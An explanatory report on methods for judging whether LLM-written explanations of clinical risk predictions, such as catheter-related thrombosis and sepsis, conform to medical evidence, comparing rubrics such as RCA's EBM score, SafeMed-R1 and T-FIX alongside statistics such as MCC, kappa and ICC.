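# Judging whether AI explanations of clinical risk conform to medical knowledge

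## Clinical risk predictions, their explanations and evidence-based medicine

A clinical risk prediction is an estimate of how likely a patient is to have or develop a condition or outcome, such as sepsis, thrombosis or death in hospital. Doctors have long made these estimates from experience, and later began using scoring systems that add up points for age, blood results and vital signs. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make them too, and many add written reasons for the prediction. These explanations are written by large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, and read like the work of a competent specialist even when the medicine or the prediction is wrong. Anyone who wants to rely on an explanation therefore needs a way to judge its content separately from its style.

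### Two routes from patient data to prose

Some designs use a large language model (LLM) to both predict the risk and explain the prediction. Shao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable Disease Prediction*, turn each row of a patient table into a sentence that lists blood results, treatments and the type of catheter. The LLM reads the sentence and returns a yes-or-no prediction and an explanation. In their own system, the Reflective Cognitive Architecture (RCA), the LLM also receives a list of written rules and a summary of how each variable is distributed among past patients. During training, the system revises the rules after each batch of wrong predictions and then checks them against the summary. Even though the LLM returns the explanation with the prediction, the stated reasons may not have produced the prediction.

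In other designs, a statistical model calculates the risk and an LLM puts the result into words. Yeh, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing large language model clinical support information with machine learning risk*, used a database of 94,458 intensive-care admissions in Boston and predicted risk with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. Given one patient who died in intensive care and one who survived, the model ranked the patient who died as the higher risk about 83% of the time. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then received the patient's data, the predicted risk and SHAP values, and wrote a report that interpreted the risk factors and suggested tests and treatment.

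Feature attribution assigns each patient variable a number for how far it pushed the model's prediction up or down. The most common method is SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations). Suppose a model's average estimate of the risk of death is 10% and its estimate for one patient is 25%. SHAP might divide the 15-point gap into +12 for a high blood lactate, +6 for age and −3 for normal kidney function. The parts always add up to the gap, although software for tree models often calculates them in log-odds instead of percentage points. A large value for lactate means that the model's estimate depends heavily on lactate, but it is not evidence that lactate causes death or that the model is right to give it so much weight.

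Shao and colleagues also used the split design, as a comparison for RCA. They gave an LLM the predictions of two statistical models, along with each model's coefficients or importance scores. One model, a regression method named Lasso, uses the same coefficients for every patient, so the LLM had to infer which factors mattered for a given patient.

How much the predicted risk and SHAP values improve an LLM's report depends on the prompt. Yeh and colleagues had another LLM score GPT-4o's reports from 0 to 100 on a 25-item scale. Adding the risk and SHAP values raised the mean score from 72.3 to 77.6 with a detailed single prompt, but only from 88.6 to 89.8 with a five-turn conversation. GPT-4o could write a report that scored almost as well without seeing the prediction, so a high quality score is weak evidence that a report closely follows the model it is supposed to explain.

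### Catheter-related thrombosis and the D-dimer test

Many cancer patients live for weeks or months with a catheter, a thin tube, in a large vein, through which nurses give chemotherapy. One common type, the peripherally inserted central catheter (PICC), enters at the arm and ends near the heart. A clot caused by the catheter is called a catheter-related thrombosis. It can block the catheter, and a piece of it can travel to the lungs. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk factors for catheter-related thrombosis in cancer patients*, put the frequency at 2.7% to 8% for clots with symptoms and 8.8% to 18% for those without. In the hospital dataset that Shao and colleagues assembled, 32 of 315 cancer patients had a catheter-related thrombosis.

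Xie and colleagues reviewed 58 studies. Several linked clots to a previous thrombosis, a raised D-dimer, and the use of PICCs rather than other lines. The studies reported conflicting results for age, body mass index and chemotherapy.

D-dimer is a fragment left when the body dissolves fibrin, the protein mesh of a clot. Laboratories commonly set the upper limit of normal at 0.5 mg/L. Few people with a clot have a level below this limit, so a normal result helps to rule a clot out, but many people without a clot have a level above it. *Diagnostic and Therapeutic Management of Upper Extremity Deep Vein Thrombosis* (Bosch, Di Nisio and colleagues, 2020) describes a study of 52 patients with suspected arm clots in which D-dimer was raised in every patient with a clot and in 86% of those without one. In a larger study of 239 patients, the test missed 8% of clots and gave a false alarm in 40%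 of patients without one.

Cancer can raise D-dimer even without a clot. *Diagnostic Approach for Venous Thromboembolism in Cancer Patients* reports that only 40 of 475 cancer patients with a suspected clot in the lung had a level below the cutoff. *Optimizing resource allocation* reports a higher share, 59% of cancer patients without a clot, so the results depend heavily on which patients a study enrols. Bosch and colleagues advise doctors to skip the test in anyone with cancer or a central line and go straight to ultrasound.

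The D-dimer test can also be used to predict later clots. *Baseline D-Dimer Predicts Subsequent Venous Thromboembolism in 23,505 Patients* reports that the best cut-off for this purpose in its cohort varied by cancer type, from 0.55 to 2.35 mg/L. An explanation that calls a D-dimer of 0.9 mg/L "high" may therefore be right or wrong, depending on the patient and why the test is being used.

### Evidence-based medicine and GRADE

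Evidence-based medicine (EBM) is the practice of basing clinical decisions on the best available research, graded by how far it can be trusted. The name spread after 1992, when Gordon Guyatt and colleagues at McMaster University in Canada set out a programme for teaching it in *Evidence-Based Medicine*, written as the Evidence-Based Medicine Working Group. The paper opens with a risk prediction. A 43-year-old man has had his first seizure and wants to know whether he will have another. Under the old approach, a senior doctor tells a junior doctor that the risk is high, without giving a number, and she passes this on. Under the new approach, she spends half an hour and $2.68 on a literature search and finds a sound study. According to the study, his risk is 43% to 51% within a year, and probably below 20% after 18 months without a seizure.

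The Working Group gave less weight to intuition, unsystematic experience and reasoning from the mechanism of a disease. It considered mechanism necessary but insufficient, since a treatment or test that ought to work in theory may fail in practice. LLM explanations often rely on mechanism. In one example from Shao and colleagues, the explanation is that age raises a 74-year-old's risk because veins grow less elastic. That is a reason to expect more clots in older patients, but studies of patients are needed to show whether they have more. Most of the studies in the review by Xie and colleagues found that they do, while one found the reverse. EBM allows statements without good research behind them, provided that the speaker admits it. The Working Group's model teacher recommends ten days of antibiotics for pneumonia and adds that the number is arbitrary, because nobody has studied it systematically.

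For questions about treatment, EBM ranks studies by design. Randomised trials, which assign treatment by chance, rank above cohort studies, which follow groups of patients over time. Case-control studies, which compare the histories of patients with and without a disease, rank next, followed by case reports and expert opinion. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question, so its quality is limited by theirs.

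The GRADE system (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) turns the ranking into a procedure with four possible results: high, moderate, low and very low certainty. Evidence about a treatment starts high if it comes from randomised trials and low if it comes from observation. Reviewers then rate it down for any of five faults:

- risk of bias in the studies
- inconsistency between their results
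- imprecision
- indirectness, when the patients or outcomes studied differ from those in question
- publication bias, when unwelcome results stay unpublished

They can rate it up for a large effect, for an effect that grows with the dose, or when the likely distortions would have hidden the effect instead of creating it. According to *A First Guideline on the Use of Pharmacogenetics in Clinical Psychiatric Practice*, further research is very unlikely to change confidence in the estimate when certainty is high, and very likely to change it when certainty is low.

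For claims about risk, unlike claims about treatments, *Use of GRADE for assessment of evidence about prognosis* (Iorio, Spencer and colleagues, 2015) starts cohort studies at high certainty, because trials tend to exclude old and very sick patients, whose outcomes matter to the estimate. In one of the paper's examples, small and medium-sized trials of a blood thinner gave a bleeding rate about a third lower than large observational studies did. An assessor who marks down a statement about risk because only observational studies support it is wrongly applying the ranking meant for evidence about treatments.

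Foroutan, Guyatt and colleagues, in *Use of GRADE for assessment of evidence about prognostic factors*, extend GRADE to single risk factors and warn about adding them up. Mechanical ventilation, a clotting disorder, liver failure, sepsis and low blood pressure are each associated with a fivefold or greater risk of serious bleeding from a stress ulcer. When researchers analysed them together, only mechanical ventilation and a clotting disorder independently predicted bleeding. Explanations of risk are usually lists like this, and a list can exaggerate the danger even when every item is true and well supported.

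### Five questions about one explanation

Shao and colleagues use a single mark from 1 to 10, the EBM score, to rate conformity to medical knowledge and evidence. An assessor may want to know several separate things, which can have different answers, as in this invented case. A 61-year-old man has lung cancer, a PICC, a D-dimer of 2.1 mg/L and no history of clots. A statistical model predicts a catheter-related thrombosis, and an LLM writes: "He has a PICC, and his D-dimer is above the usual limit, which triples his risk. His previous thrombosis raises it further." The SHAP values show that most of the prediction came from his platelet count. Ten days later an ultrasound scan finds a clot.

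| Question | What the assessor compares | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Are the medical statements accurate? | The text with accepted medical knowledge | Yes, in direction: all three are risk factors |
| Does recognised evidence support them? | The text with published studies and guidelines | For the three factors, yes; for "triples", no |
| Do they match the patient's record? | The text with the record | No: he has had no previous thrombosis |
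| Are they the model's real reasons? | The text with the model's calculation | No: the platelet count is missing |
| Was the prediction right? | The prediction with what happened | Yes |

The claim that a raised D-dimer "triples" the risk may be close to the truth. Nine of the studies that Xie and colleagues reviewed link a raised D-dimer to clots, but their thresholds and methods differed too much to calculate a common figure, so the number is unsupported but not proven wrong. The remark about a previous thrombosis is medically sound but doesn't apply to this man, and a specialist who read the explanation without his record would accept it.

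Researchers call an explanation faithful if it gives the reasons that produced the prediction, and plausible if it seems reasonable to a reader. *LExT* (Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues, 2025) scores the two separately. One answer about transplanting kidneys from elderly donors, from Google's Gemma 7B, received 0.87 for plausibility and 0.47 for faithfulness.

The clot on the ultrasound scan is only weak evidence about whether the model predicts risk accurately. If the model had correctly estimated the risk at 30%, seven in ten such patients would still stay well. Only results from many patients can show whether its predictions are accurate.

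### Measuring predictions and agreement

If ten of 100 patients develop a clot, a model that always predicts "no clot" is 90% accurate but useless. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) shows this because it uses all four counts: true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN).

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1, where 0 is no better than chance. Suppose ten of 100 patients have a clot. A model that always predicts "no clot" is 90% accurate, but its MCC is 0 by convention. A model that catches six of the ten clots and raises ten false alarms is only 86% accurate, but its MCC is 0.40. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, prefer the MCC to accuracy for this reason.

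In Shao and colleagues' thrombosis test, RCA, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, reached an accuracy of 87% and an MCC of 0.14. Together with their other published results, those figures imply that four of the 63 test patients had a clot, and that RCA found one of them and raised five false alarms. Answering "no clot" for every patient would have been 94% accurate. GPT-4.1 without RCA predicted clots in 54 of the 63 patients and had an MCC of −0.08. RCA clearly performed less badly, but four patients with clots are too few to establish that any system predicts clots well.

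Kappa measures how much raters agree when they sort things into categories, corrected for chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* compares chance agreement to raters tossing coins. Suppose two doctors each accept 90 of 100 explanations and give the same verdict on 84. They would agree on 82 by chance alone, so kappa is a poor 0.11. If each had accepted only 50, the same 84 matching verdicts would give a kappa of 0.68.

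The intraclass correlation (ICC) does a similar job for scores. It is the share of the variation that comes from real differences between the items rated. If true quality varies among explanations with a variance of 4, and the raters' inconsistency adds 1, the ICC is 4/5, or 0.80. If the same raters, just as consistent as before, score explanations that are all about equally good, with a variance of 0.25, the ICC drops to 0.20. Averaging several raters' scores raises the ICC, so raters with an ICC of 0.60 individually reach 0.82 as a panel of three. Yeh and colleagues report an ICC of 0.836 among clinicians who scored 90 of GPT-4o's reports. Those reports came from three prompts, and the scores rose steadily from the simplest prompt to the most elaborate, which increased the variation between reports and therefore the ICC.

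## Marking scales for conformity to medical knowledge

The most direct way to assess the medicine in an explanation is to have a rater mark it on a written scale. Shao and colleagues use one such scale, the EBM score. Its rubric, the written instructions for raters, divides the marks from 1 to 10 into four bands.

| EBM mark | Accuracy of the medical claims | Support for the claims |
|---|---|---|
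| 7–10 | All accurate, no errors or misinformation | Well-recognised evidence for all of them |
| 5–7 | Core claims accurate, details may be slightly imprecise, no critical errors | Minor details may lack strong evidence |
| 3–5 | Noticeable inaccuracies | Or too much reliance on low-quality evidence |
| 1–3 | Serious errors | Or unsubstantiated claims |

Raters also gave each explanation marks out of 10 for cognitive load, logical argumentation and cognitive biasing, though only the EBM mark directly assesses the medical content. The mark for cognitive load is high when a doctor can understand the text with little effort. The mark for logical argumentation depends on whether the statements are coherent, and serious contradictions reduce it to 1–3. For cognitive biasing, raters check whether the explanation covers evidence both for and against its prediction. An explanation that lists only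 supporting factors gets 1–3, while one in the top band also includes a brief reason why the opposing factors don't change the conclusion.

### Who gave the marks

Three doctors marked 100 explanations from each of five core methods, and Qwen3-30B, an LLM from the Chinese company Alibaba, marked the rest. Shao and colleagues report 90% scoring agreement between Qwen3-30B and the doctors, which is impressive if it means identical marks but not if it means marks within one point of each other. For example, RCA's thrombosis explanations, when it ran on GPT-4.1, had a mean EBM score of 8.87 and a variance of 0.76. A judge that gave every one of them a 9 without reading it would probably come within a point of the doctors more than nine times in ten. Qwen3-30B was also one of the methods compared, so it may have marked its own explanations.

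Shao and colleagues infer from the low variance of RCA's marks that the raters agreed, but marks can also lie close together because the explanations are alike or because the raters use only a few points of the scale. If three doctors each gave 8s and 9s at random, the variance would be low, but they would agree no more than expected by chance. Kappa or an intraclass correlation would have shown whether the raters agreed beyond chance, but the paper reports neither.

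In a separate test, clinicians compared RCA's explanations with those of Qwen3-235B, a larger model from the same family, and had to choose the better one on each of the four criteria. On the EBM criterion they chose RCA in 72.7% of thrombosis pairs, 74.7% of diabetes pairs and 73.3% of heart disease pairs. The number of clinicians is three in the paper's text but five in its table. The percentages fit three, because three clinicians who each judge 50 pairs per dataset make 150 choices, and all twelve percentages in the table correspond to a whole number of choices out of 150. Five clinicians would have made 250 choices, and no whole number out of 250 rounds to 72.7%.

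The preference for RCA is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the three clinicians always chose alike, leaving only 50 independent choices per dataset, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way, and RCA would still be above 50%. But a forced choice shows only which explanation is better, so both could be good or both could contain errors.

The two systems score almost the same on the 1 to 10 scale. Qwen3-235B averaged 8.71 for EBM on thrombosis, while RCA averaged 8.47 with Qwen2.5 and 8.87 with GPT-4.1. Clinicians who had to choose saw a difference that barely shows in the marks, probably because most marks are near the top of the scale. Shao and colleagues report mean EBM scores for 26 methods on three datasets, and 74 of the 78 means are 7 or higher. The scale can still detect some differences. When Shao and colleagues removed the step in which RCA checks its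 rules, the mean EBM score for heart disease explanations with GPT-4.1 fell from 8.79 to 6.70.

### Two marked explanations of thrombosis risk

The paper includes two explanations with their marks. One concludes that a 74-year-old man with lung cancer, a PICC and a D-dimer of only 0.1 mg/L is at raised risk. It scored 7 for EBM, 7 for cognitive load, 6 for logical argumentation and 5 for cognitive biasing. The other concludes that a 46-year-old woman who had a PICC, was receiving chemotherapy and had a D-dimer of 0.33 mg/L is at low risk. It scored 10 for EBM, 9 for cognitive load, 10 for logical argumentation and 9 for cognitive biasing.

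The explanation of the man's risk gives a reason for each factor that raises it. For example, treatment to the chest can damage blood vessels, and the PICC injures the lining of the vein. His normal platelet count, haemoglobin and weight appear only in the last sentence, with no explanation of how they affect the chance of a clot. Shao and colleagues say the explanation "lacks professional support" where it lists such lower-risk features, and this is the only fault they name under EBM.

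Most of the reassuring findings in the woman's explanation come with a comment. For example, it says that a normal D-dimer indicates that her body is breaking down little fibrin, and that a normal platelet count suggests that she doesn't have too many platelets. The D-dimer comment describes a mechanism, but the platelet comment only restates the result. Neither comment is evidence in the EBM sense, and neither the woman's explanation nor the man's cites a study. The man's explanation lost marks for leaving out reasons, but the woman's lost none for leaving out the research behind its reasons. The woman's explanation also lists chemotherapy as an established risk factor for catheter-related thrombosis, although the studies that Xie and colleagues reviewed conflict on this.

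Both texts discuss the granulocyte-to-lymphocyte ratio (GLR), which compares two kinds of white blood cell and is a rough marker of inflammation. According to the man's explanation, "some studies" suggest that a ratio above 1.8 may reflect inflammation that raises the risk of clots. This is one of the most specific claims in either text, and a literature search could test it, but Shao and colleagues don't mention it when they justify the 7.

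They do praise the statement in the woman's explanation that the threshold for this ratio is still debated, and admitting uncertainty is good practice in EBM. However, RCA's thrombosis prompt includes a sample explanation in which the normal threshold "is still under debate", so the LLM may simply have copied the caveat. The caveat is still true, but an assessor can learn little from it about whether the system can judge the strength of evidence for itself. The same sample gives a 6.5-fold risk of thrombosis for chemotherapy patients without naming a source, so the prompt also includes an example of an uncited number.

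The bare list of normal findings in the man's explanation lowered its marks on more than one scale. Under cognitive biasing, Shao and colleagues object that the explanation lists the evidence of lower risk without connecting it to the risk of a clot. Under logical argumentation, they object that some features connect poorly with that risk, and under cognitive load, that so many low-risk findings make the summary of a high-risk prediction harder to follow. The four low marks largely reflect one weakness, but a reader may count them as four. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) deals with this by having raters record each error once, with an identifier, and link every mark it lowers to that identifier.

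Shao and colleagues give a stranger reason for the woman's 9 for cognitive load, which is that doctors can grasp the argument "without the need to additionally verify the professionalism of the information". A text that appears not to need checking therefore gets a higher mark for readability, even if a check would find errors.

### What a single EBM mark leaves open

The marks 3, 5 and 7 each belong to two bands. The man's explanation scored 7, which can mean either that every claim is accurate and well supported or that some minor details lack strong evidence. Shao and colleagues' comments fit the second meaning, but a reader who saw only the number couldn't tell which one applied. Bands of 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–10 would remove the overlap.

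The top band, which takes up four of the ten marks, would still be a problem. Nothing in the rubric separates a 7 from a 10, since all the claims in this band are already accurate and well supported. Most of the differences between methods in the paper fall within this band. When one method averages 8.9 and another 8.5, the raters preferred the first for reasons that the rubric doesn't state. The band also requires every claim to be accurate, which is more than a rater can know. *PsyInterviewee* (2026), which covers simulated mental-health interviews, defines its highest mark more cautiously, to mean that the procedure confirmed no error, without certifying that there is none.

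The scale also combines accuracy with strength of evidence. An explanation can get a 4 because it contains noticeable inaccuracies or because it relies on weak studies. A developer would need to correct the medical content in the first case and find better research or soften the wording in the second, but the mark doesn't show which is needed. The general medical rubric in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) has separate criteria for factual errors and for claims that the medical literature does not support. It also has a criterion that a recommendation should name the guideline it follows, where relevant. RCA's raters had no such requirement to apply, so an explanation can receive a 10 without citing anything, and the rater must then judge from memory whether evidence exists.

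The rubric doesn't define "well-recognized evidence" either. One doctor might accept a large cohort study as good evidence about a risk factor, as GRADE does for prognosis. Another might apply the ranking for treatments and take marks off for a lack of randomised trials. A third might accept whatever appears in textbooks. Shao and colleagues use the term EBM in the rubric to refer to medical knowledge and evidence, but in their introduction it also covers agreement with the statistics of the patient dataset.

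The invented case of the 61-year-old man with lung cancer shows how the scales apply to a single explanation. Under the RCA rubric, the unsupported claim that a raised D-dimer "triples" his risk is probably a minor detail, which suggests a mark between 5 and 7. The previous thrombosis that he never had need not lower the mark, because the EBM bands don't cover the patient's record. On the 1 to 5 scale that Jiang and colleagues propose for factual accuracy, a plausible but undocumented finding about the patient, such as this thrombosis, counts as an unsupported claim and lowers the mark to 2.

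### SafeMed-R1: separate marks for medicine and language

*SafeMed-R1* (Ding, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese medical LLM and the standard doctors used to mark its training material. The material was multiple-choice medical questions, each with an answer and a written chain of reasoning. Doctors first marked each question and answer 0 or 1 for whether it was relevant, correct and sufficient, then marked the reasoning on five scales.

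| Scale | Marks | Lowest mark | Highest mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical correctness | 0–2 | Incorrect | Correct |
| Terminology and language | 0–2 | Non-standard or colloquial | Accurate and professional |
| Clinical usefulness | 0–2 | No value | Helpful or insightful |
| Reasoning structure | 0–1 | Disorganised or with leaps | Coherent and stepwise |
| Information sufficiency | 0–1 | Missing or too generic | Complete coverage |

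The main difference from RCA is the separate mark for language. A polished explanation with false medicine can get 2 for terminology and 0 for correctness, and a clumsy but sound one can get the reverse. RCA's raters have a scale for readability but none for professional vocabulary, so a rater impressed by the vocabulary may give a higher EBM mark. A separate scale lets raters record that impression elsewhere, but Ding and colleagues did not test whether this keeps style from affecting the correctness mark.

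With only three levels, each mark has a definition and no two levels overlap, but the middle level of the correctness scale is broad. "Partially correct" could describe a slightly wrong reference range or a wrong drug dose in an otherwise good answer. The scale also covers the final conclusion, not just the clinical facts. That works for an exam question with a known answer, but an assessor marking a risk prediction would have to mark the facts alone, because nobody yet knows the outcome.

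None of the five scales measures whether research supports a statement. The doctors judged whether statements were right, and Ding and colleagues state that their records trace how doctors reviewed the material, not which literature supports it. The claim that a raised D-dimer "triples" the risk would therefore be hard to mark. A doctor who agreed that it increases the risk might give the claim 2, and one who distrusted the number might give it 1.

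| Fault in an explanation | RCA scales | SafeMed-R1 scales |
|---|---|---|
| False medical statement | Lowers the EBM mark | Lowers medical correctness |
| Claim without good evidence | Lowers the EBM mark, but looks the same as an inaccuracy | No scale for it |
| No source cited | No penalty | No penalty |
| Unprofessional wording | No scale of its own | Lowers terminology and language |
| Contrary evidence left out | Lowers cognitive biasing | May lower information sufficiency |
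| False statement about the patient | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |

Under the SafeMed-R1 standard, doctors discarded a question if its answer was wrong or more than one option was correct, and any other item that got less than full marks was sent for rewriting. This makes the standard a good filter, because a high mark for language can't make up for a low mark for correctness. However, doctors may mark generously if they have to rewrite the items they mark down.

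Only 0.44% of explanations scored 0 for medical correctness, and 92.1% got full marks for terminology. The scores may be high partly because the 160 doctors, nearly half of them in their first or second year of residency, worked quickly. They finished in two months, and at least two clinicians approved each of the 311,088 items that Ding and colleagues kept. That is about 65 approvals per doctor per day, including weekends, which leaves little time to look anything up.

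Ding and colleagues also misread two of their own scales. They call reasoning structure and information sufficiency the bottlenecks because about 94% of explanations scored only 1. Their text says that all five scales run from 0 to 2, but the highest mark for these two is 1 in the published standard, so those explanations got full marks.

A smaller test in the same paper supports marking accuracy and conformity to guidelines separately. Two senior clinicians and a clinical pharmacist rated answers to 30 medication-safety cases on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing whether SafeMed-R1 or junior doctors had written them. Their ratings for medical correctness showed no statistically significant difference between the two. For consistency with guidelines, the median rating was 5 for SafeMed-R1 and 4 for the junior doctors. A single EBM mark would have combined these results into one modest advantage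 for SafeMed-R1.

### Capping the mark after a serious error

An explanation with nine accurate statements and one dangerous one should not get a good mark. The RCA rubric helps prevent this by including serious medical errors in its lowest band, but it doesn't define "serious" and has no rule for an explanation that fits two bands. A rater could instead put the explanation with one dangerous statement in the 3–5 band, for inaccuracies that "do not completely invalidate the explanation", or give it a 6 because most of it is right.

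Under a cap, one serious error would limit the mark to 3, however good the rest was. Several recent rubrics work similarly. In *PsyInterviewee*, raters start from 5 and subtract a penalty for errors about the patient's history and condition. One minor error leaves 4.2, one material error leaves 3.2, and one severe error leaves at most 2. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) uses a veto. Three AI judges mark an answer for different qualities, one of them safety. The final mark is normally their average, but a safety mark at or below a set threshold replaces the average.

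The difficulty is then deciding which errors are serious. In the invented case, the false history of thrombosis might be a minor error, because the man's other risk factors still stand, or a severe one, because a doctor might start a blood thinner because of it. Under the penalties from *PsyInterviewee*, the mark is 4.2 if the error is minor and 2 if it is severe. A cap can therefore increase disagreement between raters even as it makes each mark easier to interpret. In doubtful cases, *AI Consilium* (2026), a test of AI second opinions, has raters give the lower mark if the fault could affect the diagnosis, the patient's risk or the treatment. Jiang and colleagues advise against adding a cap unless the assessors fixed its trigger and value in advance.

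A cap on marks for explanations with serious errors would probably have changed few of RCA's published results, unless the raters were missing such errors or letting an explanation's strengths offset them. GPT-4.1 without RCA had a mean EBM score of 8.30 on thrombosis, with a variance of 1.13. If that variance describes individual marks, at most 4% of them can have been 3 or lower, because a larger share would have made the variance higher. In that case, the raters rarely used the band for serious errors. A cap would have lowered a mark only where a rater noticed a serious error and still gave more than 3.

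Even a strict cap has little effect on an average. Suppose that 95 of 100 explanations deserve a 9 and five contain a serious error. If lenient raters give those five a 6, the mean is 8.85. With a cap of 3, it is 8.70, still well inside the top band. For this reason, *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) records critical failures separately from its weighted total. Jiang and colleagues also propose a separate flag for safety-critical errors, which a high overall mark cannot cancel, but they have not yet tested how well raters using their rubric agree. With a flag, the report on those 100 explanations would include the number with serious errors as well as the mean.

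## Checking each claim against criteria written by experts

With a flag for serious errors, a reader knows that an explanation contains one, but not which statement is at fault. To find it, assessors can split the explanation into atomic claims, single statements that they can check one at a time. The invented explanation of the 61-year-old man's risk of thrombosis has only two sentences, but it contains five claims:

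- he has a PICC (true)
- his D-dimer is above the usual limit (true)
- a raised D-dimer triples the risk (unsupported)
- he has had a thrombosis before (false)
- a previous thrombosis raises the risk (true)

Raters who disagree about how serious the false history is can still agree on all five verdicts.

Splitting also loses information. When "His D-dimer is raised, but his cancer could account for that" is split into two claims, neither includes the sentence's point that the result means little in this patient.

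*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) compares an explanation's claims with a list of criteria that specialists have approved for each prediction task. It measures expert alignment, the extent to which an explanation relies on the factors that specialists use for the same prediction. In its opening example, two models correctly predict a high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. One model cites the patient's age of 37 and visible distress, which clinicians would not prioritise. The other cites a temperature of 102 °F (38.9 °C) and a fast heart rate, which clinicians do use.

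The specialists work on the list only once, and an LLM can then score any number of explanations against it. Scoring by hand is much slower. Havaldar and colleagues mention an earlier study in which seven physicians assessed just 18 explanations about sepsis.

### The four stages of T-FIX

T-FIX covers seven tasks in cosmology, psychology and medicine. The medical tasks concern sepsis, cardiac arrest and finding safe places to cut during gallbladder surgery. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, did the scoring for the main results.

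It first splits the explanation into claims that make sense on their own and merges restatements. Without merging, a model could raise its score by repeating a good point in different words.

A filter then removes claims that the patient's data don't support, such as invented observations, and claims that don't help to explain the prediction, such as general background or restatements of the prediction. On average, 76.8% of claims pass. The rest score 0 but still count towards the total number of claims.

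Next, GPT-5-mini takes each criterion in turn, gathers the remaining claims that relate to it, and gives the group one of three labels.

| Label | Score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | The claims are specific and capture the whole criterion |
| Partial | 0.5 | The claims are vague, too general or lack key details |
| None | 0 | The claims are unrelated to the criterion, misread it or contradict it |

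Havaldar and colleagues at first scored each claim alone, in steps of 0.1. The specialists objected that some criteria need several facts at once. These fine-grained scores also varied from run to run, and it was unclear how a 0.4 differed from a 0.6.

In the last stage, a claim that belongs to several groups gets the highest score among them. The final score is the average over all *n* claims from the first stage.

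ClaimAlign(i) = the highest ExpertAlign(k) among the criteria k whose groups contain claim i, or 0 if there are none

T-FIXscore = (ClaimAlign(1) + ClaimAlign(2) + … + ClaimAlign(n)) / n

Havaldar and colleagues prove that only one way of combining a claim's scores across criteria meets their conditions, which is to take the highest. A claim that matches one criterion should keep that criterion's score. Weaker matches, however many, should neither lower the score nor raise it above the best match, so the claim's score must be that of its best match.

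T-FIX grew out of a benchmark for explanations that consist of groups of input features instead of prose. *The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) found that popular methods for producing them aligned poorly with expert knowledge. The FIX score averages over every feature in the input, so an explanation scores lower if it leaves any out. T-FIX averages over only the claims an explanation makes, so omissions don't lower its score.

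### Scoring an invented explanation

Suppose a 71-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with a temperature of 38.9 °C, a heart rate of 118, a lactate of 3.4 mmol/L and a platelet count of 480 × 10⁹/L. An LLM predicts a high risk of sepsis and writes: "She is 71, and sepsis progresses faster after 65. Her temperature is 38.9 °C, so she has a fever, and her heart rate is 118. Her lactate is up. Her platelet count of 480 shows that her organs are failing. Sepsis can kill within hours."

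| Claim | Criterion | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 71, she is at an age when sepsis progresses faster | Age 65 or over | Complete | 1 |
| Her temperature is 38.9 °C | Two or more SIRS signs | Complete | 1 |
| Her heart rate is 118 | Two or more SIRS signs | Complete | 1 |
| Her lactate is up | Lactate of at least 2 mmol/L | Partial | 0.5 |
| A platelet count of 480 shows organ failure | Rise in the SOFA score | None | 0 |
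| Sepsis can kill within hours | – | Removed by the filter | 0 |

SIRS, the systemic inflammatory response syndrome, requires at least two abnormal signs from temperature, heart rate, breathing and white cell count. The temperature and heart rate each score 1 because GPT-5-mini scores them together. The heart rate also relates to the shock index, which is heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure, but this match is partial and scores 0.5 because the explanation doesn't give the patient's blood pressure. The heart rate keeps the higher score of 1 rather than the average of 0.75.

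The lactate claim lacks a number. The platelet claim passes the filter because the count is in her record and the LLM offers it as a reason, but it is medically backwards. SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) adds points for a low platelet count, and the T-FIX criterion gives a threshold of 100. Havaldar and colleagues use a raised platelet count as one of their examples of a badly aligned claim. The remark that sepsis can kill applies to every patient with sepsis, so it doesn't explain this patient's risk.

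The score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 6, or 0.58. Removing either the platelet claim or the harmless remark about sepsis would raise it to 0.70, so a false statement about organ failure lowers the score as much as a platitude does.

Even a dangerous error barely lowers the average. An explanation with nine fully aligned claims and one that dismisses a very low blood pressure as normal still scores 0.9. T-FIX keeps a label for every claim, so with some changes an assessor could count contradictions and invented findings separately. The changes are needed because "none" covers both contradictions and irrelevance, and the filter scores both invented findings and background remarks as zero.

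Short explanations also have an advantage. If the LLM had written only the sentence about the woman's age, it would have scored 1.0 without mentioning her fever, heart rate or lactate. Havaldar and colleagues don't penalise omissions in single explanations because most good ones refer to only three to five criteria. Instead, they measured coverage across a whole dataset and found that GPT-5-mini's sepsis explanations drew on the criteria fairly evenly.

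### Where the criteria come from

OpenAI's o3 deep research tool searched the literature and drafted each list of criteria with citations. Specialists then deleted wrong or irrelevant criteria, added missing ones and refined others, but left about 90% of the draft criteria unchanged. Either the search was good, or specialists find it easier to approve a plausible list than to notice what it lacks. Asking another specialist to write a list without seeing the draft would help settle this, but Havaldar and colleagues don't report such a test.

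The sepsis list has nine criteria. Besides the five that came up in the woman's case, it includes low blood pressure, high scores on two bedside scales (qSOFA and NEWS), and early orders for antibiotics or blood cultures. It doesn't cover a weakened immune system, recent surgery or the site of the infection. If the woman were taking a drug that suppresses her immune system, that would be a sound reason to worry, but a claim about it would probably score 0.

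The criterion about antibiotics and cultures is also odd because doctors order them when they already suspect a serious infection, so an explanation that cites the order repeats the doctor's suspicion as a reason. The benchmark's definition of sepsis also uses cultures and antibiotics as evidence of infection.

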